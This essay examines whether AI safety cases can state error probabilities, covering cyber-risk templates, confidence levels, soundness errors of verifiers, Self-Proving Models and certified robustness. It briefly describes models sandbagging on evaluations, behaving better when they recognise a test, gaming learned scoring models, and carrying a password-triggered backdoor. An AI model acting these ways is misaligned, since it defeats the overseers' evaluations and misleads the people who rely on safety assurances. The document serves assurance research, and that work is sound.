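# Can safety cases for AI systems carry quantified error probabilities?

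## What a safety case claims, and what an error probability could measure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The conclusion of the argument is called its top-level claim. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and the people who decide, such as a board or a regulator, read the result. Unlike a file of test results, a safety case requires the developer to explain why the results are enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since the reader presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

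Safety cases come from British industrial regulation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals, because they believed that operators knew best how to meet them and that detailed rules would lag behind the technology. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the accidents at King's Cross and Clapham, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries have adopted the method on its face validity, without conclusive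 evidence that it works.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, picked up in 2024. That August, the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (then the AI Safety Institute), reasoned that capability tests were enough to argue that current models were safe, because those models lacked the capabilities to cause the most severe harms. More capable models, it reasoned, might need other kinds of argument. Safety cases can also accommodate developers' different approaches to safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now requires one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold above which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will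 not contribute to catastrophe, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Some safety engineers object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case from the first design decisions until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release.

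### One claim, taken apart

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out what a safety case for hacking might look like. Its claim about cyber risk, as later authors word it, is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence is whatever supports them (test results, expert opinion, company procedures), and arguments are the inferences that connect the two. The claim about cyber risk splits into two sub-claims. The first is that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards off. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

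For conventional attacks, the template starts with a scenario, such as the system helping a technically literate amateur find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers cannot run that scenario, so they substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The evidence is that, on these exercises, the system does not raise the amateur's score to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next rank up. The steps from scenario to score hold only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the testers drew out the system's full ability, and the system did not underperform on purpose. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine one of these steps if upheld. Goemans and colleagues supply several, including that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the system is bad at.

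Tests cannot cover attacks that nobody has imagined, so the other branch relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in this branch with invented figures to test it. In their example, the developer detects a new type of attack and shuts the system down within seven days, and seven days of a novel attack cost less than $1 billion, because no past novel attack has cost more in the week after its detection. They then add a defeater, which is that staff under pressure may not follow the emergency plan. The inference from past attacks to AI-enabled ones looks at least as weak. Feakins and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the original template puts the evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks without arguing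 why the evidence supports it.

All of this is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Such arguments weaken as systems become more capable. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warned in November 2024 that confidence in them should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that another threshold, on automating AI research, was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

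The running claim contains no number. Goemans and colleagues chose the word "unacceptable" because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative risk threshold reliably, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field had. They also acknowledge that they treat each claim as either fully established or not, and they propose attaching probabilities in later work. But a claim needs precise terms before it needs a probability. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined a published case for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its top-level claim depended on the term "severe harm", which the case did not define. They had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion.

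### Four different probabilities

Anthropic's policy now requires Risk Reports, which the company describes as documents that "quantify risk". But *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, lists quantifying confidence as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that "the error probability" of a safety case could mean any of four numbers, which measure different things.

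The failure probability is how often a defined failure occurs, per message, task, demand or hour, under stated conditions. For example, on the mix of requests that users sent last month, a system might give working attack code to someone who should not have it in one task out of 10,000. This probability depends on both the system and its surroundings, so it can change when the surroundings do, and it exists whether or not anyone has measured it. The input distribution is the population of inputs with their frequencies, and an attacker who has learned which phrasing gets through brings a very different distribution from last month's users. The unit also matters, because one failure in 10,000 tasks means a hundred failures a day if the system handles a million tasks a day. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give an illustrative safety objective that uses a yearly figure, under which risk is unacceptable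 if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No developer could observe that rate directly, and deriving it from per-task test results would take a long chain of argument.

A statistical procedure's confidence level is how often, over repeated use, it gives a bound that holds. If many testers each drew fresh tasks and applied the same 95% procedure, at least 95 in 100 of them would, in the long run, report an upper bound above the true failure rate. The tester chooses the confidence level in advance, and a higher level requires more tests or a looser bound.

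Soundness error comes from the theory of proof-checking. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claimed output, possibly after questioning the model that produced it. Its soundness error is the largest probability that it accepts a wrong output, whatever the input and whoever argues for it. This probability comes from the verifier's own random choice of what to check, so the bound requires no assumption about the input distribution and holds even if an adversary chooses the input. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes proofs in a special format that a verifier can check by reading only a few bits, with a soundness error of one half. Each further run halves the error, so after twenty runs the verifier would accept a false statement with a probability of less than one in a million. The designer gives up certainty because a checker that never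 accepts a false proof has to do much more work. The method also needs a statement with an exact mathematical meaning, which "unacceptable cyber risk" lacks.

Credence is a person's or group's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. For example, a reviewer who has read the cyber case and its open defeaters might think it 80% likely that the argument holds. Another competent reviewer might say 60%, and no experiment would show directly which of them was right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20. The resulting 95% confidence is a property of the forecasting and its rationale, separate from the forecast itself. The comparison helps distinguish a claim from the trust in it, but it makes confidence in a safety case seem better grounded than it is. A forecaster can count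 past forecasts, while the developer of a new kind of AI system has hardly any past cases to count and has to rely on judgement for the number. In a study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety case practitioners took a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and one took a positive view.

### "At most one failure in 10,000 tasks, with 95% confidence"

A sentence like this gives only two of the four numbers, though it sounds like a complete statement of how wrong a safety case might be. "One in 10,000" is an upper bound on the failure probability, and "95%" is the confidence level of the procedure that produced the bound. A tester could justify the sentence by drawing about 30,000 tasks at random and seeing no failures, because if the true rate were above one in 10,000, a run that long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95%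 is not the probability that this particular bound is correct. To calculate that probability, someone would first have to say how plausible the various failure rates were before the test, and the result would be a credence.

Neither number is the probability that the argument is flawed. The argument can fail even if the arithmetic is correct. The test tasks may look little like real use. The judge, meaning the person, program or model that labels each output as harmful or harmless, may miss some kinds of harm. The system may also have recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. More testing of the same sort fixes none of these problems, because it only tightens the bound on how often the judge labels outputs harmful under test conditions.

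*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. The smaller the stated probability, the more that condition matters. For example, a reviewer might accept the bound of one failure in 10,000 tasks but see a 5% chance that the test tasks misrepresent real use, in which case she would expect one failure in 100. Overall, she would then expect about six failures in 10,000 tasks, which is six times the reported bound. Most of that increase comes from the possibility that the test tasks are unrepresentative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that the upper limit on its risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety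 assessment is flawed.

A developer has some choice about where to put the uncertainty. Barrett, Fox and colleagues contrast a flat claim, that the system poses no cyber risk, with a graded one, that the probability of harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. The graded claim is weaker but may deserve more confidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, advise anyone who wants a probability for the system itself to write it into the claim and argue for it explicitly. That seems right, if only because another party can then test the figure and find it false, which is hard to do with a general expression of confidence.

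### Averages, guarantees and answers that a verifier can check

The arguments a developer can make also depend on the kind of assurance that comes with the model's outputs. Suppose the model is used to check whether a piece of software has a certain security flaw.

Average accuracy means that the model is right on, say, 99% of files like those in the test. That may be enough for ordinary users, but it gives no assurance about any particular file, and an attacker can choose to submit only files from the other 1%.

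A guarantee that holds for every input leaves no such gap. An engineer might prove that the software enclosing the model never opens a network connection, whatever the model writes. The proof covers rare and malicious inputs as fully as common ones, but only for the property and the set of inputs that the engineer specified. It would not rule out the model giving a user bad advice, for example.

With verifiability, the model has to convince a verifier of each answer before anyone relies on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such design, the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a fixed verifier questions the trained model about every answer it gives. The probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is no higher than the soundness error, and this bound holds for every prover, including a deceptive one. How often the model manages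 to prove its right answers is an average over an input distribution, but when it fails, the only harm is that the user goes without that answer. This trade-off is attractive to a developer worried about harm, provided that someone can write the verifier. Running a working exploit in a test environment proves that a program has a flaw, but proving that a large program has none is far harder, and nobody has a verifier for the claim that a deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

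A developer can choose a soundness error or a confidence level beforehand, then do the computation or test runs needed to reach it. Nobody can choose a failure probability that way, and a reviewer's credence should shift only when the evidence improves or someone answers a defeater. We therefore need evidence on which of these four numbers a developer can control before deployment, and how much computation or testing that takes.

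## Theory: average accuracy, guarantees for every input, and verifiability

The benefit to a designer of fixing the soundness error in advance depends on how that error relates to the accuracy of a model's answers. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), gives the fullest account of this relationship. It uses three numbers, α, s and β, to describe Self-Proving Models, which have to convince a verifier that each answer is correct.

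The number α measures ordinary accuracy. Suppose that inputs x come from an input distribution μ, and that a function F* gives the one correct answer to each input. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give different answers y to the same x. The model is α-correct if

Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α,

where the probability covers both the draw of x and the model's own randomness. A developer can estimate α by testing the model on questions with known answers. As an average, α gives no assurance about any one answer.

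### How an interactive proof works

The numbers s and β depend on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to get a verifier to accept a claim. The prover may lie and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has much less computing power but can ask randomly chosen questions.

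A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Showing that they are different is harder, because two graphs with 20 dots each allow more than two quintillion relabellings, and nobody knows a type of short written proof that rules them all out for every pair of different graphs.

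Interaction makes it easy to check a claim that two graphs differ in more than their labels. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess, and each round catches the false claim with probability one half. Over thirty rounds with fresh coin flips, the probability that a false claim gets through is less than one in a billion.

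The method works because the prover cannot predict the verifier's coin flip. If the verifier used no randomness, the prover could work out every question in advance, and the exchange would be no more powerful than an ordinary written proof (Gozon and Tian, 2026, *Self-Proving LLMs*, notes on an MIT lecture by Goldwasser and Orr Paradise).

In the setting of Amit and colleagues, the claim is that y is the correct answer to x. A verifier for F* has to satisfy two conditions:

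- Completeness: some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the correct answer F*(x) with probability 1, for every input x.
- Soundness: for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. The bound holds even if the prover has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. It also holds for models that do not exist yet, because the proof of soundness concerns only the verifier, which a person writes as an ordinary program and analyses on paper.

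A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is of limited practical help because completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists but gives no way to train one, and the general construction relies on polynomial arithmetic that looks nothing like the text language models learn from.

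The theory also needs β because a trained model will sometimes give a wrong answer, or a right one that it cannot prove. The model's verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when x is drawn from μ and the same model produces both the answer and the proof. A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β. Like α, β is an average over the input distribution, and a developer has to measure it.

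### What acceptance is worth

A high β together with a small s implies that the model is accurate. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Every acceptance involves either a right answer or a wrong one. Right answers contribute at most p to the probability of acceptance, and wrong answers contribute at most s(1 − p), since the verifier accepts each of them with probability at most s. So

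β ≤ Pr[accept] ≤ p + s(1 − p) ≤ p + s,

and therefore p ≥ β − s. A model with a verifiability of 0.90, facing a verifier with a soundness error of 0.01, is right at least 89% of the time.

The bound is loose, but the developer can get it without knowing the correct answers. The definition of β does not include F*, so the developer can estimate β by running the verifier on a million unlabelled inputs and counting the acceptances. That could be valuable for tasks that are too hard for people to grade.

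A user will care more about a different number, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr[wrong | accept] = Pr[wrong and accept] / Pr[accept] ≤ s(1 − α) / β.

If α = 0.95, β = 0.90 and s = 0.01, and users ask a million questions, the model gets about 50,000 wrong, and the verifier accepts at most about 500 of those. The verifier accepts about 900,000 answers in total, so at most about 0.06% of accepted answers are wrong, or one in 1,800. Without the verifier, one answer in 20 would be wrong. About 100,000 questions go without an accepted answer, although the model got about half of them right.

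If there is no answer key for estimating α, the first derivation can be used instead. It shows that at most (1 − β)/(1 − s), or about 10%, of answers are wrong, and the bound on wrong accepted answers rises to about 0.11%.

*Odds Law* (2026) does the same calculation with odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1. The verifier is about 95 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so acceptance raises the odds to about 1,800 to 1. *Odds Law* has to assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the model's, given whether the answer is right. A sound verifier makes this assumption unnecessary, because s is an upper limit on the chance that it accepts any particular wrong answer.

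A safety case can claim s = 0.01 against anyone, but the 0.06% applies only to users whose questions resemble those in the test. Soundness gives the probability that the verifier accepts an answer if it is wrong. The probability that an answer is wrong if the verifier accepted it also depends on how often the model is wrong, which varies with the input distribution. If an attacker submitted only questions that the model always gets wrong, the verifier would still reject at least 99% of the answers, but every answer it accepted would be wrong.

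### Repeating the check

To reduce the error below s, the designer can run the verifier k times with fresh random choices and accept only if every run accepts. The bound for a single run holds against every prover, including one whose answers depend on the earlier runs, so each run multiplies the error by at most s, and the total error is at most s^k. With s = 0.01, three runs reduce the bound to one in a million.

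The number of runs needed depends on how likely a single run is to catch a false claim. In another protocol that Gozon and Tian describe, the prover claims to have coloured the dots of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, and wants to keep the colouring secret. The prover encrypts the colour of each dot, and the verifier picks one line at random and asks to see the colours at its two ends. If the claim is false, at least one line must fail the check, but in a graph with 1,000 lines the verifier may have only one chance in 1,000 of picking it. In that case, it takes about 14,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing a false claim to one in a million.

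Repetition only takes the honest prover more time, because it succeeds in every run. A trained model may do worse. Suppose the verifier accepts a model's answers 90% of the time in a single run. If the failures are random and independent, the model will get through three runs only 73% of the time. If it fails on the same questions every time, β stays at 90%. Even in the worse case, the bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to about 7 in 100 million, so a developer who can tolerate more unanswered questions gets a much stronger guarantee. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for language models that check mathematical proofs. When a proof must be accepted in every run, adding runs catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs.

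But the formula s^k fails for verifiers without a proven soundness error. These include language models, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges, and people, who do not carry out every check exactly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a trained verifier accepted 23% of flawed proofs in a single pass. Requiring eight passes to agree reduced this to 15%. If the passes were independent and each had a 23% chance of accepting any flawed proof, the rate would have been below one in 100,000. The reduction was probably so small because some flawed proofs fool the model nearly every time. An average error rate of 23% allows this because, unlike a soundness error of 23%, it does not limit the chance of accepting each flawed proof to 23%.

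An attacker can raise the risk again by making repeated attempts. Someone who can submit N wrong answers gets at least one accepted with a probability of up to 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is 63% for s = 0.01 and 100 attempts. The designer therefore has to decide how many attempts to allow for and what total risk to accept, then calculate the error allowed per attempt. To keep the total risk over a billion attempts below one in 1,000, the error per attempt has to be at most one in a trillion, which takes six runs of this verifier. Each further run allows for 100 times as many attempts at the same total risk, so it takes fairly few extra runs to counter a persistent attacker.

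Ordinary users can cause the same problem by accident. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check should ask the model again or find a better model. If the model always gets that question wrong, a user who asks 100 times has up to a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A safety case that cites s should probably also include the number of retries the system allows.

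The table compares the error probabilities that go with α, s and β.

| Notion | Error probability | Where the chance comes from | Who can lower it | What it means for one particular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case correctness | 1 − α: the answer is wrong | The draw of the input from μ, and the model's randomness | The developer, by training a more accurate model; a change in users can raise it again | Nothing beyond the average for the whole distribution |
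| Soundness | s: the verifier accepts a wrong answer | The random choices of verifier and prover, for any fixed input | The verifier's designer, by repeating the check | If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s |
| Verifiability | 1 − β: the verifier does not accept the answer | The draw of the input, and the randomness of both model and verifier | The developer, by training the model to prove its answers; a change in users can raise it again | Nothing until the verifier has run; a rejection can mean a wrong answer or a failed proof |

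### Training a model to prove its answers

Soundness depends only on the verifier, so bad training lowers β but cannot raise s. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to raise β.

Transcript Learning starts with an honest prover, which can be a slow conventional program. The developer runs it against the verifier on many inputs, records the exchanges that end in acceptance, and trains the model to reproduce them word by word, with the answer first and the proof after it. Amit and colleagues prove that this reaches an average verifiability of 1 − ε with a number of transcripts proportional to (C/ε)², where C is the maximum length of the prover's messages. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many transcripts, and so does doubling the length of the proofs. The theorem assumes that the training problem is concave, which is generally not true for neural networks, so it is more useful for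 identifying which factors matter than for predicting how many transcripts a real model will need.

When no fast honest prover exists, the developer can sometimes choose the proof first and build the input from it. For example, certain cryptographic systems need a prime number p along with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but the developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. A model trained on inputs generated this way may learn patterns specific to them and then do badly on inputs from elsewhere.

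Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback does not require transcripts. The model answers a question and tries to prove the answer to a simulated verifier, and the training program adjusts the model only when the verifier accepts. The model can therefore learn only if it already succeeds some of the time, so Amit and colleagues first train it with Transcript Learning.

*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes how this method spread from late 2024 under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", first to improve language models at mathematics and instruction-following, and then in medicine and robotics. The paper notes that the verifiers in this work have "rarely been provably sound". A developer who trains a model this way gets better performance but has no soundness error to cite in a safety case.

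### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested their methods on a simple problem, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. For 92 and 78 it is 2. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −11 and 13, such that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. The verifier checks this equation and that 2 divides both 92 and 78. A wrong answer cannot pass, because any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides −11 × 92 + 13 × 78, which is 2, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier needs no randomness or questions.

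The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, which is less work than finding the divisor. Verification is useful only if it takes less work than proving, since otherwise the verifier could do the whole computation itself.

The model was a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, with small numbers more common than large ones, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

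| Training method | Correct answers (α) | Correct answers with a valid proof (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model was right almost every time but could not prove nearly four in ten of its right answers. Accuracy and the ability to prove answers are separate skills, at least for a small model. The bound β − s can also be loose, since here it would have guaranteed an accuracy of only 60.3%.

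Verifier feedback helped, but slowly, in a run that took more than a month on a single graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps to the training transcripts worked far better, with runs of about 75 minutes each. The transcripts included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor, and a simple program removed these steps before the proof reached the verifier. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the transcripts included, so they were not simply carrying out the steps they had seen.

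With the best model, out of every 1,000 pairs, the verifier would accept about 960 answers, all of them right. It would reject about 40, roughly 26 of them right and 14 wrong. The verifier would never accept a wrong answer, even though this model is slightly less accurate than the one that gives only answers.

This demonstration uses a problem that computers solved long ago. Each new task requires its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. Paradise lists a single model that can prove its answers to many verifiers as an open problem.

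### Answers that are nearly right

So far each question has had exactly one correct answer, and all other answers have counted as equally wrong. Amit and colleagues relax both assumptions with a loss function ℓ(x, y), which is 0 if y is a correct answer to x and rises towards 1 as the answer gets worse. A model is (α, λ)-correct if its loss is at most λ with probability at least α.

Their example is counting the prime numbers up to some x below a billion. The loss is the absolute error divided by a billion, so a user who can accept an error of up to 1,000 would set λ to one in a million. An honest prover must be able to prove any exactly correct answer, and the verifier may accept an answer with a loss above λ with probability at most s. Neither condition covers answers in between, so a count that is off by 500 may pass or fail.

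The derivation above still holds if we replace "correct" with "loss at most λ". A β-Self-Proving model therefore gives an answer within the tolerance with probability at least β − s. The same definition allows for questions with many correct answers, or none. In the cyber example, if the question asks for an input that makes a program crash, any such input could count as a correct answer.

This makes the theory much more flexible. A safety case could use it for a numerical estimate with a stated tolerance, but someone still has to write down the loss function.

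### What counts as correct

Everything so far assumes F* or a loss function, so someone has to define a correct answer for every possible input, precisely enough to write a verifier and prove its soundness error.

The claim "this sum is right" meets that condition because its meaning does not depend on who asks or why, but the claim "this reply is harmless" does not meet it. Whether an explanation of how a piece of malware spreads is harmless depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, and two careful reviewers who knew all of that might still disagree. Without an agreed F*, the soundness error is undefined because nothing determines which acceptances were mistakes.

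A developer can replace the vague claim that a reply is harmless with a precise one, for example that a program in the reply never writes to the disk. A verifier might well check that with a tiny soundness error s. But the safety case must still argue that a program that never writes to the disk is harmless. That argument is open to the usual defeaters, and s does not include the probability that it is wrong.

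*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers that are sound, easy to run and hard for a trained model to fool exist today only where the subject is already formal, as with proof checkers, running programs and the rules of games. It also argues that the substitutes used elsewhere, such as human raters and language-model judges, all fail once a model has had enough training against them. This is a strong generalisation, but it rests on some evidence. When researchers trained models against a fixed, learned scoring model, the score kept rising after the real quality of the outputs had peaked and begun to fall.

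Even in mathematics, a formal definition may differ from what people meant, so a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. For proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, *ProofVMM* (2026) recommends auditing the formal statement separately from the proof. It mentions a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in which the automatic translation into Lean had silently changed an assumption.

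*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) tries to bring human judgement inside the theory by treating it as an oracle, a black box that both prover and verifier can question but not inspect. Suppose a language model has written a long legal contract, and a passage counts as correct if a human expert would approve it. The correct verdict on the contract is then whatever a fixed procedure would produce after consulting the expert about every passage. Any mistakes in the expert's judgement become part of the definition of a correct verdict. The aim is to let the verifier confirm that verdict while asking the expert only a few questions.

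Earlier researchers had proved that no interactive proof with a single prover can do this efficiently for every procedure. If the verdict depends on every reply from the expert, the verifier has to check them all. Debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge, is one way to avoid this problem, but Chen and colleagues point out that it assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth.

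They keep to one prover and restrict the oracle or the procedure instead. One version requires the oracle to be a simple algebraic function (a low-degree polynomial). That can work for a database, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement. The other version requires the procedure to be robust, so that its verdict stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the expert's replies change. The verifier can then spot-check the replies. In the most efficient protocol, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε, so a procedure that tolerates errors in 1% of replies might need on the order of 100 questions, however long the contract is.

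Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest adding robustness where it is missing, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. This seems reasonable for judging a contract's overall quality, but much less so for judging safety. A manual with 1,000 passages is dangerous if even one passage gives working instructions for an attack, so a single judgement in 1,000 can decide the verdict. The tolerance ε is then below one in 1,000, and the verifier needs about as many human judgements as there are passages. Asking several people about each passage would make each judgement more reliable, but the verdict would still depend on one passage, which the verifier would still have to look for.

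## Formal proof: what can be guaranteed for every input

It is hard to show by testing that a system never fails, for the same reason that spot checks will probably miss one dangerous passage in a manual of 1,000 passages. Suppose a system accepts N different inputs and fails on exactly one. A tester who tries n different inputs at random finds the failure with probability n/N, so she has to test 95% of all inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

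Few systems are small enough to test on every input. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and running a billion tests a second for a year would cover less than 0.2% of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^94 possible 20-word inputs.

A failure on one such prompt hardly affects average accuracy, but it matters if somebody knows the prompt, such as an employee who secretly trained the model to respond to a password.

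Choosing tests more cleverly helps only if the tester knows something about the system. For any set of tests a system has passed, we can describe a second system that gives the same answers on all of them but fails on some other input, so we cannot distinguish the two from test results alone. The tester might rule out the second system using a known property, for example that small changes to the input never change the answer. An engineer might instead prove the claim from the program's code. Or a run-time check might inspect every output before it takes effect, so that nobody has to foresee which inputs cause bad outputs.

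### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to build a classifier that provably resists such changes up to a certain size.

They start with any classifier f that copes well with random noise. To label an image x, the new "smoothed" classifier g adds noise to every pixel value, asks f for a label, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. In symbols, g(x) is the label c that maximises

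Pr[f(x + ε) = c],

where ε is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

Now suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the image. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If δ is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like the noisy copies of the original, so f cannot treat the two groups very differently. Let p be the probability that f labels a noisy copy of the original "cat". The worst case for the defender is a classifier that says "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other, with δ pointing straight across the boundary. In that case, the probability of "cat" falls to

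Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For any other f with the same p, it falls by no more than this. The result stays above one half, so that "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.25 and f classifies 99% of noisy copies as "cat", then R is about 0.58, and no change smaller than R can alter g's output. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder for f to recognise, which lowers p.

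Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p, by a method that gives a bound above the true p with probability at most α.
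4. If the lower bound is above one half, report the label and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, give no answer.

The developer chooses α in advance. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would extend the radius only to about 4.3σ.

In a safety case, 1 − α is a confidence level. The uncertainty it describes comes from the random sampling of noise, which an attacker cannot influence. If the lower bound on p is correct, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including changes no tester would have thought of. A developer who certifies 1,000 images at α = 0.001 should still expect up to one false certificate.

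On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes with a norm below 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test images, g gave the right label and CERTIFY showed that no such change could alter it. The guarantee covers every such change to a certified image, but the 49% is an average over an input distribution.

A norm of 0.5 is also a very small change. An attacker could use it all on one colour value of one pixel, moving that value by half its range. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Rotating the picture slightly would far exceed it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball of this kind around each image. Researchers have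 since certified regions of other shapes and proved negative results about the method.

A certificate of stability also does not show that the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), for example, uses CERTIFY to measure the radius around an attacker's doctored image within which the smoothed classifier will reliably keep giving the wrong label.

### What certificates exist for language models

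Smoothing is hard to apply to text because a small edit, such as deleting "not", can completely change the meaning. Researchers have certified narrower properties for language models.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to one particular prompt satisfies a formal constraint. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a program can work through the tree of possible replies and add up their probabilities. The constraint must be one that stays broken whatever text follows, so that the program can discard a whole branch at the first violation. If the finished replies that satisfy the constraint have a total probability of 90%, and the discarded branches 4%, then the true probability lies between 90% and 96%. More computation narrows this range. Unlike an estimate from sampling,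 the range needs no confidence level, because the program adds up the model's own probabilities. But it covers only one prompt, and a developer who wanted the same assurance for every prompt would again have to check the 10^94 combinations.

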